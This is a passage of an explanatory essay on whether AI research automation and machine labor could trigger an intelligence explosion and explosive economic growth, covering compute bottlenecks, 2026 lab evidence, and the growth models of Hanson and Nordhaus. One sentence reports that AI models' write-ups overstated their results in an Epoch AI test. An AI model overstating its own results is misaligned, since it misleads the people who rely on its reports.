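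The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers get in each other's way. Computing power probably grew alongside the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers came from the extra computing. Chan and colleagues warn of this bias. If λ were 0.8 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would slow progress by about 14%. Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

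AI systems doing research would vastly outnumber human researchers from the start. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for uncertainty. The leading companies employ thousands. Taken literally, the equation with λ = 0.8 would turn a ten-thousandfold increase in researchers into progress about 1,600 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for the initial speedup is only about eightfold, because progress depends on more than the number of researchers.

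### Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

AI researchers mainly need computing capacity to test their ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough capacity to run 100 large experiments a month. With a thousand times as many researchers, it would choose the experiments more carefully, but it would still have only 100 results a month to learn from.

Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They hold the stock of compute fixed and derive a condition for explosive growth at each level of elasticity:

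- If the elasticity is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the simple equation.
- If it is exactly 1, λ times the weight of labor in research must be larger than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, labor's weight would have to exceed 75%.
- If it is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

If labor and compute are poor substitutes (an elasticity below 1), a loop that runs on software alone almost certainly fails to produce an explosion. It would require a negative β, which is a very demanding condition because even a fixed team of human researchers would then eventually produce an explosion without any help from AI.

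The data don't settle which case applies. Chan and colleagues conclude from Whitfill and Wu's work that the loop fails if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also increases the effective size of the models that experiments must keep up with. But researchers can already predict some behavior of large models from very small ones. If AI researchers got much better at this, they could learn more from the same compute.

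### How well AI did research in 2026

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some of the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite a later Anthropic figure that better measures autonomy: AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

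Neither share measures progress. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reasons that engineers would have produced even more code if coding took far less effort and the extra code were also very valuable. So either coding takes much less effort and the extra code adds little, or it takes only somewhat less effort and the extra code is worth a lot.

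AI does best when someone else sets the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which matters for the compute dispute because a discovery that works only on small models does little to improve the next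 large one.

AI has done worse on tests that leave more of the thinking to it. The research group Epoch AI asked whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither model had seen the method. They had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments (Owen and Bye, 2026), and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test covered only one method, so it can't establish how often AI would fall short, but it does show that models that write excellent code can still be poor at finding a new idea that works.

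AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a still more open-ended test that Kirgis and colleagues ran in July. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and had the papers' authors judge the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favor their own approach. Still, a self-improving system would have to decide for itself which results to believe, and these agents completed work that experts on the question did not accept.

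In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Retraction Watch reported that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI.

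These results show that AI can do more than recombine what people already know, but mathematics suits it unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little compute, so agents can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Some parts of AI research, such as making code run faster, offer equally clear feedback, but finding out whether a new training method helps a very large model can take months and a great deal of compute.

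Solving a hard problem also does not necessarily make AI better. In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), based on a proof by an internal Anthropic model. The paper overturned two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. One running-time exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, which saves only about 2% of the steps even with a trillion numbers as input, ignoring any extra overhead. This is the gap between abilities that Chalmers worried about, since a machine can be superb at theory without getting much better at building its successor.

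### How much AI has sped up its own development

The most direct evidence on machines improving machines came in November, when METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Benchmark scores for the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the change to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

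This finding is tentative. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

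Part of the speedup may come from reasoning models rather than from machines improving machines. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures and links it to these models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. People could have invented them without any feedback loop, and a new kind of model can raise the growth rate for a while without making it keep rising.

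Employees' estimates are much higher than the measured speedup. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If λ were 0.8, 12 times the research effort would make progress about seven times as fast, not twice. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the staff were describing the latest model and the benchmarks covered a whole year. But people may also overrate how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR survey from May 2026 typically thought that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates.

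Researchers disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold if staff really were four times as productive. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that a fivefold speedup of labor would be enough. In the research equation, Redwood's guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.43 and the fortyfold figure to about 0.19, if all progress came from software. Some progress comes from additional compute, so the true values for software would be higher. The lower λ is, the more slowly ideas must get harder to find for the loop to keep accelerating.

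Some academics see no sign of an explosion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that progress would continue and might or might not speed up, and that he didn't see a game changer in Anthropic's evidence. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that AI has not yet made research productive enough for progress to accelerate without more people or compute, but think newer systems are probably getting close. Researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among human staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research to estimate *r* properly, but the companies publish little of this.

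## Whether machine intelligence would make economic growth explode

Faster AI research would speed up the rest of the economy only if machines could do the work of providing things like food, houses and medical care, or help people do more of it. Nordhaus set the threshold for his economic singularity at growth of 20% a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years, compared with roughly a generation at 2% or 3% a year.

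Enthusiasts for the singularity have seldom given such a figure. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea after Vinge, offered a quantitative theory in a 2001 essay. But he avoided forecasting national output in his best-known book on the singularity, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*.

### Hanson's argument from past growth eras

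Robin Hanson, the economist whose shoreline metaphor Vinge borrowed, was much bolder in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He divided history into eras of fairly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population rose from around 10,000 to 4 million over about two million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. After farming began, doubling took about 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the doubling time of world output has fallen to about 15 years. Growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast again with industry. Hanson reasoned that after another such transition, the world economy would double every week to every month.

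The numbers are not quite consistent. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. The shorter times seem to come from an older model. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output. In his preferred version, the industrial economy is still speeding up toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, and a jump like the earlier ones would then cut it to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

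The predicted doubling time depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four exponential curves, which fits the same history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Doubling every four years would mean growth of 19% a year, while doubling every two weeks would multiply output by 67 million in a year.

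Hanson also used data up to 1900 to test how well each version predicted twentieth-century growth. World output grew 37-fold, compared with predictions of 35-fold from the sum of four curves and 22-fold from his preferred version. The timing of the next transition is even less certain. One calculation with the preferred version gave a date of 1976 or 1996, and another, based on how long animal brains kept growing before humans appeared, gave 2072.

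All these forecasts rest on two transitions, and the evidence on the older one is thin. The series has only two data points before 10,000 BC, both population estimates. For most of history, the output figures are also derived from population, by assuming that people lived near subsistence. The two transitions show that growth can change speed dramatically, but they can't establish that a third will happen, and they provide very little evidence of how large it would be. In the 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster era within a century.

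An earlier extrapolation of growth failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Growth began to slow within about a decade, and a little over eight billion people were alive on that date.

Economists also disagree about whether growth within an era is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't account for. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2% at first, but by only 1% once it reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that professional forecasts fit this pattern too. The pattern doesn't directly contradict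 Hanson, because output also grows when populations grow or people save more. Philippon also finds breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, when the yearly gains became larger. But if he is right, productivity growth tends to slow in percentage terms between breaks, and history offers less support for a fixed doubling time in each era.

Hanson's explanation of what could cause another jump is more persuasive than the pattern. A change in labor could cause one because about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas industries such as farming, energy and construction are each too small a part of a rich economy. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, companies could make new workers much faster than families can raise and educate them, which Hanson thought could double or quadruple growth by itself. The cost of these workers would then fall as quickly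 as the cost of computing, and a larger computer industry would also improve its products faster.

Hanson expected such machines to be copies of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any machine that does the same jobs at a low cost. The machines don't have to become more intelligent than people, so the argument would hold even if the doubts about self-improving AI were justified.

The argument also fits a common explanation of past acceleration, in which larger populations had more ideas and better ideas fed larger populations. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion among people interested in the long-term future, one participant suggested that population growth drove the historical speedup but would not do so again. Richer families now have fewer children, which has broken the feedback loop. Machines that replace workers could restore it, because a richer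 economy can afford to build more of them. Whether they would depends on how well they substitute for people, which can't be determined from history.

### How cheap information could make growth accelerate

Nordhaus puts the elasticity of substitution at the center of his model. The economy makes a single product from labor and information capital, which includes computers and software. The number of workers, *L*, stays fixed. The amount of information capital is *K*, and the productivity of each unit is *A*, which improves at a constant rate *h*. If capital receives a share α of income, output grows at the rate

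*g* = α × (*h* + *k*)

where *k* is the growth rate of *K*. So an improvement in computers matters in proportion to computers' share of the economy. If α is 5%, making computers 10% better raises output by only half a percent.

The share changes as information becomes cheaper. With a constant elasticity σ, the ratio of capital's income to labor's is

α / (1 − α) = constant × (*A* × *K* / *L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

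Effective information capital per worker, *A* × *K* / *L*, keeps rising because computers keep improving. The outcome depends on the sign of the exponent.

If σ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and capital's share never changes. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so *k* equals *g*, and growth settles at α × *h* / (1 − α). With a capital share of 30% and computers that improve by 10% a year, the economy grows by 4.3% a year forever.

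If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative. Computing becomes so cheap that it accounts for a vanishing part of the economy, even though people use enormous amounts of it. Capital's share tends to zero, and so does growth. Further improvements in computers hardly matter, because the economy is short of labor and computers can't make up for the shortage.

If σ is above 1, capital's share tends to one and labor no longer limits output, which becomes proportional to *A* × *K*. People invest a fixed fraction of output in more capital, so the growth rate of capital is proportional to *A*, which grows by 10% a year. An economy whose capital grows by 5% a year would reach 20% after about fifteen years and 80% after about fifteen more. Growth accelerates even though computers improve at a steady 10% a year, because information capital produces more information capital.

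Nordhaus simulates this case with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even as labor's share of income shrinks.

The long delay follows from the equation for shares. At an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is only 0.2. For capital's share of income to rise from 30% to 80%, its income relative to labor's has to increase about ninefold, which requires about 70,000 times as much effective capital per worker. At an elasticity of 1.5, an 800-fold increase would be enough. A moderately higher elasticity could therefore bring the singularity forward by decades, and economists have trouble measuring the elasticity.

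### Cost disease and bottlenecks

Consumers can also slow growth through Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four musicians, while factories need fewer and fewer workers for the same output. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity improves least.

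If an economy spends half its money on computing services, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on haircuts, whose output doesn't grow, total output grows by 10%. Growth drops to 2% if computing becomes so cheap that 90% of spending goes on haircuts, but rises to 18% if cheaper computing instead attracts 90% of spending. It can never exceed 20%, so demand alone can't produce the unlimited acceleration of Nordhaus's supply-side model.

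Nordhaus found that American industries with the fastest price declines had lost a little of their share of spending. The shift lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six sectors close to information technology gained spending as their prices fell, but he found no consistent evidence that the low prices caused this.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the same reasoning to the tasks within production. If output needs many different tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another, then the tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea to explain why AI could become far cheaper without raising output much. Firms may use it mostly for tasks that were not holding them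 back.

For example, suppose a product needs 100 tasks, with one worker on each and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Machines take over 90 of the tasks and do them at almost no cost. If the 90 displaced workers stop working, output can rise at most tenfold. If they move to the remaining ten tasks, it can rise at most a hundredfold. Further improvement in the machines at those 90 tasks doesn't raise either limit.

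Yet output starts growing again as soon as machines take over more tasks. If they take over 99 and all the workers move to the last one, output reaches 10,000 times its original level. If the number of tasks left to people halved every decade, output would quadruple every decade, growing about 15% a year. So the bottleneck limits output at any given level of automation, but the limit rises as automation spreads. Real growth would be slower, because these figures assume that the machines work almost without limit and that every displaced worker can learn the remaining tasks.

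In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Tom Davidson argues that the ceiling on growth disappears if machines can do everything. Standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labor, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. Davidson also argues that people who trust none of the models should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up so much over history.

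Nordhaus makes a similar point with pilots. Going from two pilots in a cockpit to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none raises that figure without limit. Evidence from machines that help workers may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of machines that replace them. The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether some essential work will remain beyond machines for long, and how quickly machines will take over the rest.

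Physical work is an obvious candidate. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu show that growth from AI reaches a limit if intelligence and physical production are poor substitutes. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites their paper as a limiting case. Nordhaus was less worried about physical limits. A desktop computer uses about a ten-trillionth as much energy per calculation as the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, so in principle output can grow much faster than the resources it consumes. Nobody has achieved a similar gain in efficiency in making steel or moving furniture.

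### Nordhaus's six tests

The model makes predictions that economists can compare with national statistics. The paper that Nordhaus published in 2021 has six tests, which he applied to American data running mostly to about 2015:

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor should be above one. The estimates were so close to one that he could not tell which side they fell on. Information capital seemed to replace other inputs more easily than capital in general did, though perhaps not computing equipment after 2000.
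2. Productivity growth should be rising. Instead it had peaked in the 1950s, and total factor productivity grew by only 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014.
3. Capital's share of income should be rising toward 100%. It had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 since 2000. At the faster pace it would reach 80%, the level at which growth passed 20% in the simulation, around 2100, give or take twenty years.
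4. Capital should be growing ever faster relative to output. It had slowly fallen relative to output since 1960.
5. Information capital should be taking over the capital stock. Its share was rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, but would need more than a century to dominate.
6. Official statistics might be missing a surge in productivity, as Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had suggested. If businesses were buying much better digital tools than the statistics recorded, productivity should have accelerated in the industries that used them. It had not.

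So two tests supported a distant singularity, three went against it, and the test of the elasticity was unclear.

The six tests in the 2015 draft were slightly different, judging by the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*. They did not include the elasticity, but they did include whether capital was rapidly getting cheaper and whether wage growth was accelerating. The data contradicted both. In a 2015 blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as wrong. He also noted that the best estimates put the elasticity below one, which would rule out the singularity in Nordhaus's model. By 2021 the evidence on the elasticity had therefore gone from unfavorable to inconclusive. Nordhaus still concluded that the singularity was not near, but he called the conclusion tentative and said the tests could give early warning.

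A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Nordhaus had searched historical data for something that would show up there only after it had happened. If intelligence began to improve itself once it crossed some threshold, the earlier economic data would show no sign of it.

This is a serious problem for the projections to 2100, because they extend trends that reflect the elasticity from a time when computers could do only some tasks. If a new generation of machines could suddenly do most jobs, the elasticity could jump from below one to well above it, and the tests would have provided little warning. Governments also usually publish output figures only every three months, and an economy that doubled every month would grow eightfold between reports.

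The tests are more useful for detecting a gradual singularity, which is the only kind that Nordhaus's model describes. Even after a sudden breakthrough in software, companies would have to build chip factories, power stations and robots before the economy could produce more houses or medical care, and this would show up as investment. Investors who saw the change coming would also move interest rates and share prices. These signs are likely to appear before productivity growth speeds up, though they may reflect mistaken expectations.

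### What the indicators showed in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a tracker that the lab updates monthly, revives three of Nordhaus's six tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped two others because they are hard to measure regularly, and the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way it would move. Companies may build a great deal of capital before it raises output, which would push the ratio up, but in a fully automated economy each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall.

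The tracker adds measures such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12 indicators. On July 1, 2026, the lab classified them as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labor productivity growth; capital's share of the full cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in primary energy use |
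| Mild (4) | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business capital |

No indicator counted as contradictory evidence, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

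The word "strong" can mislead. For each indicator, the economists fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and then simulate what later values might look like if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence, and a value above 95% counts as strong. An indicator that was already rising in the 2000s can therefore reach the top category by continuing to rise. Both strong indicators did this, and the lab says that each continues its historical upward trend, which is much less dramatic than a break caused by AI.

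If nothing had changed since 2010, about two of the 12 indicators would still be expected to fall in the mild or strong categories by chance, with one or none in the strong category. Six fell in the mild or strong categories, which is more than chance would normally produce. But three of those six measure the growing share of software or information equipment in business capital, so they are not independent evidence.

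The two electronics and industry measures come closest to testing the loop that Hanson and Nordhaus described. They trace each dollar spent on a product through its whole supply chain and divide it between the owners of capital and workers. A capital share of 100% would mean that machines made the product, and the machines used to make it, with no human labor. Both measures have been flat, or falling slightly in the case of electronics, so in mid-2026 the industry that makes computers was no closer to running without people.

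Labor productivity had looked more promising in February. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His estimate came after the government cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had still grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than people had thought.

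Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from years of investment in AI. New general-purpose technologies often require a lot of money and effort before they raise output, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. But he said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm the trend. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was not convinced, and joked that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. By July, Brynjolfsson's own lab found that labor productivity growth was still in line with recent levels.

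Even if output per hour keeps growing at 2.7% a year, that is far from an explosion. It would double in 26 years instead of 50, and living standards could rise faster, but the United States has had years of such growth before. The gains also seem to come from a small part of the economy. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries make up about 6% of the American economy outside farming, yet contributed more than 40% of the speedup in total factor productivity growth after 2017. They warn that a few leading AI companies can dominate the aggregate figures, so a rising capital share may reflect those companies' profits rather than machines replacing workers across the economy.

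Investment has changed much more than productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, who give a forecast of $755 billion for 2026. That would equal 2.4% of American output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The companies spend some of the money on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some of it abroad.

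AI investment counts toward output even before anyone uses the new equipment. Wachter and Wachter report that it accounted for about a fifth of the American economy's 2.2% growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. This kind of growth comes from building data centers and doesn't show that AI has made other work more productive.

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what companies expect. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If companies are at least breaking even on their investments, the jump in spending implies that they expect productivity in the AI sector to become about 2.7 times as high. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to American output by 2030. By comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the tasks that AI can do and estimated that productivity would rise by about 0.7%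 over ten years.

The paper then allows for more jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. Its most extreme outcome, the "singularity scenario", adds 58 percentage points by 2030 according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. Even 58 points over four years is about 12% a year of extra growth, short of Nordhaus's 20%.

The spending is good evidence that a few very large companies take the possibility of rapid growth seriously, but it is weaker evidence that rapid growth will come. Companies can be wrong, as many telecommunications companies were in the 1990s. They may also invest to avoid losing customers to a rival. A search company that spends $100 billion to protect its existing profits could be making a sensible decision even if the investment adds little to total output.

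Interest rates should reflect the expectations of a much wider group. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand more interest. The Stanford tracker counts July's somewhat high real rate as mild evidence. But Wachter and Wachter calculate that even if people expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, because uncertainty about AI would also make people want safe investments. Investors could therefore see a substantial chance of a large boom even when interest rates are ordinary.

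## How automation takes over tasks, and what slows it

How fast an economy can grow and what happens to its workers both depend largely on how many tasks machines can't do, and for how long. Economists study this with a task model, in which production is divided into many tasks, each done by either people or machines. A job consists of several tasks. An accountant enters figures, looks for errors, explains the results to clients and signs the accounts, so software that enters the figures doesn't necessarily replace the accountant.

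### Hanson's rising sea

Robin Hanson used a shoreline metaphor in an essay for IEEE Spectrum to explain how automation affects wages. He described all the tasks in the economy as a landscape, in which a task's height is people's advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground. The sea covers the tasks that machines do best, and it rises as machines get cheaper or smarter.

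When machines take over tasks, people lose that work. But most tasks in an economy complement each other, so cheap machine work also makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Hanson's example is the mass-produced car of the 1920s. Machines did most of the assembly, which raised the pay of machinists and car designers because much more money depended on their work, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson thought the gains had outweighed the losses in most cases so far.

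Automation may not take over tasks at an even pace in future. Suppose office workers earn $40 an hour, and a machine that can do all their work costs $400 an hour. The machine's cost halves every year. For three years nobody loses a job to it, because even at $50 it costs more than a person. Wages may well rise in those years, as cheaper machines elsewhere make office work more productive. In the fourth year the machine's cost falls to $25, and employers no longer have any reason to pay a person more than that.

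If machines were close to taking over only one occupation, its workers could move to another, as American farmers did. Hanson worried that a vast array of jobs could be almost within reach of machines at the same time, so that a small further advance would automate them all. Workers would then have few other jobs to move to. Some jobs might remain, since rich people may still want human beings to serve and entertain them, and pay for those jobs could even go up. But wages would have risen for a long time beforehand, giving no warning of the change.

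Hanson expected a plateau because copies of human brains would be about as good as people at nearly everything. The abilities of AI in 2026 are much less even. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds it still well behind people in important areas. AI with uneven abilities should take over tasks more gradually. There could still be a plateau, though, because the tasks left to people in many different jobs may be similar.

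### Three effects on one job

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo turned the task model into a standard account of automation, with three effects. People lose work when machines take over a task (the displacement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the remaining human work (the productivity effect). Finally, new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines create further work.

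Suppose 1,000 people write valuation reports. Each report takes ten one-hour tasks, and people earn $40 an hour, so a report costs $400. AI then learns to do some of the tasks for $2 each. The number of jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. In the table, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5% when the response is weak and by about 1.5% when it is strong.

| Tasks AI does | Cost of a report | Jobs if demand is weak | Jobs if demand is strong |
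|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | $210 | 690 | 1,314 |
| 9 | $58 | 263 | 1,811 |
| 10 | $20 | 0 | 0 |

With strong demand, employment in this trade keeps growing until AI does 90% of the work, and then it falls to zero. Someone who studied the trade only up to that point would conclude that AI creates jobs.

New tasks can bring some work back. If AI does nine tasks and someone has to spend an hour checking them, each report takes two hours of human work and costs $98. The checking raises the number of jobs from 263 to 404 if demand is weak, but lowers it from 1,811 to 1,649 if demand is strong, because it makes reports more expensive. A new task that customers wanted would be better for workers in either case.

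The example unrealistically keeps the wage at $40, when a trade that suddenly needed 1,811 trained people and had only 1,000 would have to pay them more. The example also leaves out the rest of the economy, where customers can spend the money they save when reports get cheaper.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence on new tasks comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles. Clerks use the index to classify the jobs people write on their census forms, and when a title keeps turning up that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether to add it. *New Frontiers* estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The bureau added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health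 counselor" in 1970 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010.

The 60% figure is rough because the bureau doesn't count the people under each title. The economists assumed that if half the titles in an occupation are new, half its workers hold them. Detailed records from 1940 only partly support this. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but fewer than the assumption implies. A new title also isn't always new work. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, long after people began recommending wine in restaurants.

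Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions create work. They compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, as one for an automatic mail processor did, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, as one for a method of strengthening fingernails did. An augmentation patent could make the occupation's output better or more varied.

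New job titles appeared where augmentation was high, and automation did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. To check that the inventions caused these changes, the economists used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern. They also found signs that automation has reduced demand for labor more since 1980 than before, while the benefit from augmentation has not grown, but they caution that their measures are too coarse to be sure of this.

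New work has been plentiful, but automation doesn't automatically create it. Human work can also shrink while new tasks keep appearing at the same rate. If machines take over 2% of human tasks each year and new tasks add 2%, the amount of human work stays the same. If machines take over 5% instead and new tasks still add 2%, the number of human tasks halves in about 23 years.

AI could also take the new tasks. Nils Nilsson made this argument in 1984, and it has become stronger. In the past, people nearly always did new tasks first, because nobody understood the work well enough to build a machine for it until people had done it for a while. An AI system that learns from examples or written instructions may be able to take on new tasks without that delay. Hanson pointed out that the owners of intelligent machines could train a few of them intensely and then copy the best, while people have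 to be trained one at a time.

Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they could not measure those tasks because the census records only the work people do. The data therefore show how much new work people got but not how much went straight to machines.

### Whether automation climbs from low jobs to high ones

Vinge expected automation to move steadily up the job ladder. But in the decades when computers spread through offices and factories, automation most affected jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Programmers had to write down every step in advance, so computers were good at work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, and much of this work paid middling wages. Low-paid work such as cleaning hotel rooms and high-paid work such as managing a hospital are both very hard to reduce to rules.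 Economists call the result job polarization, in which employment grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinks in between.

The new job titles show the same shift. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid production and clerical jobs. After 1980, it appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For workers with college degrees, new professional jobs fully offset the decline in new middle-skill work, while for workers with no education beyond high school, the replacements were mostly low-paid jobs in personal and health services.

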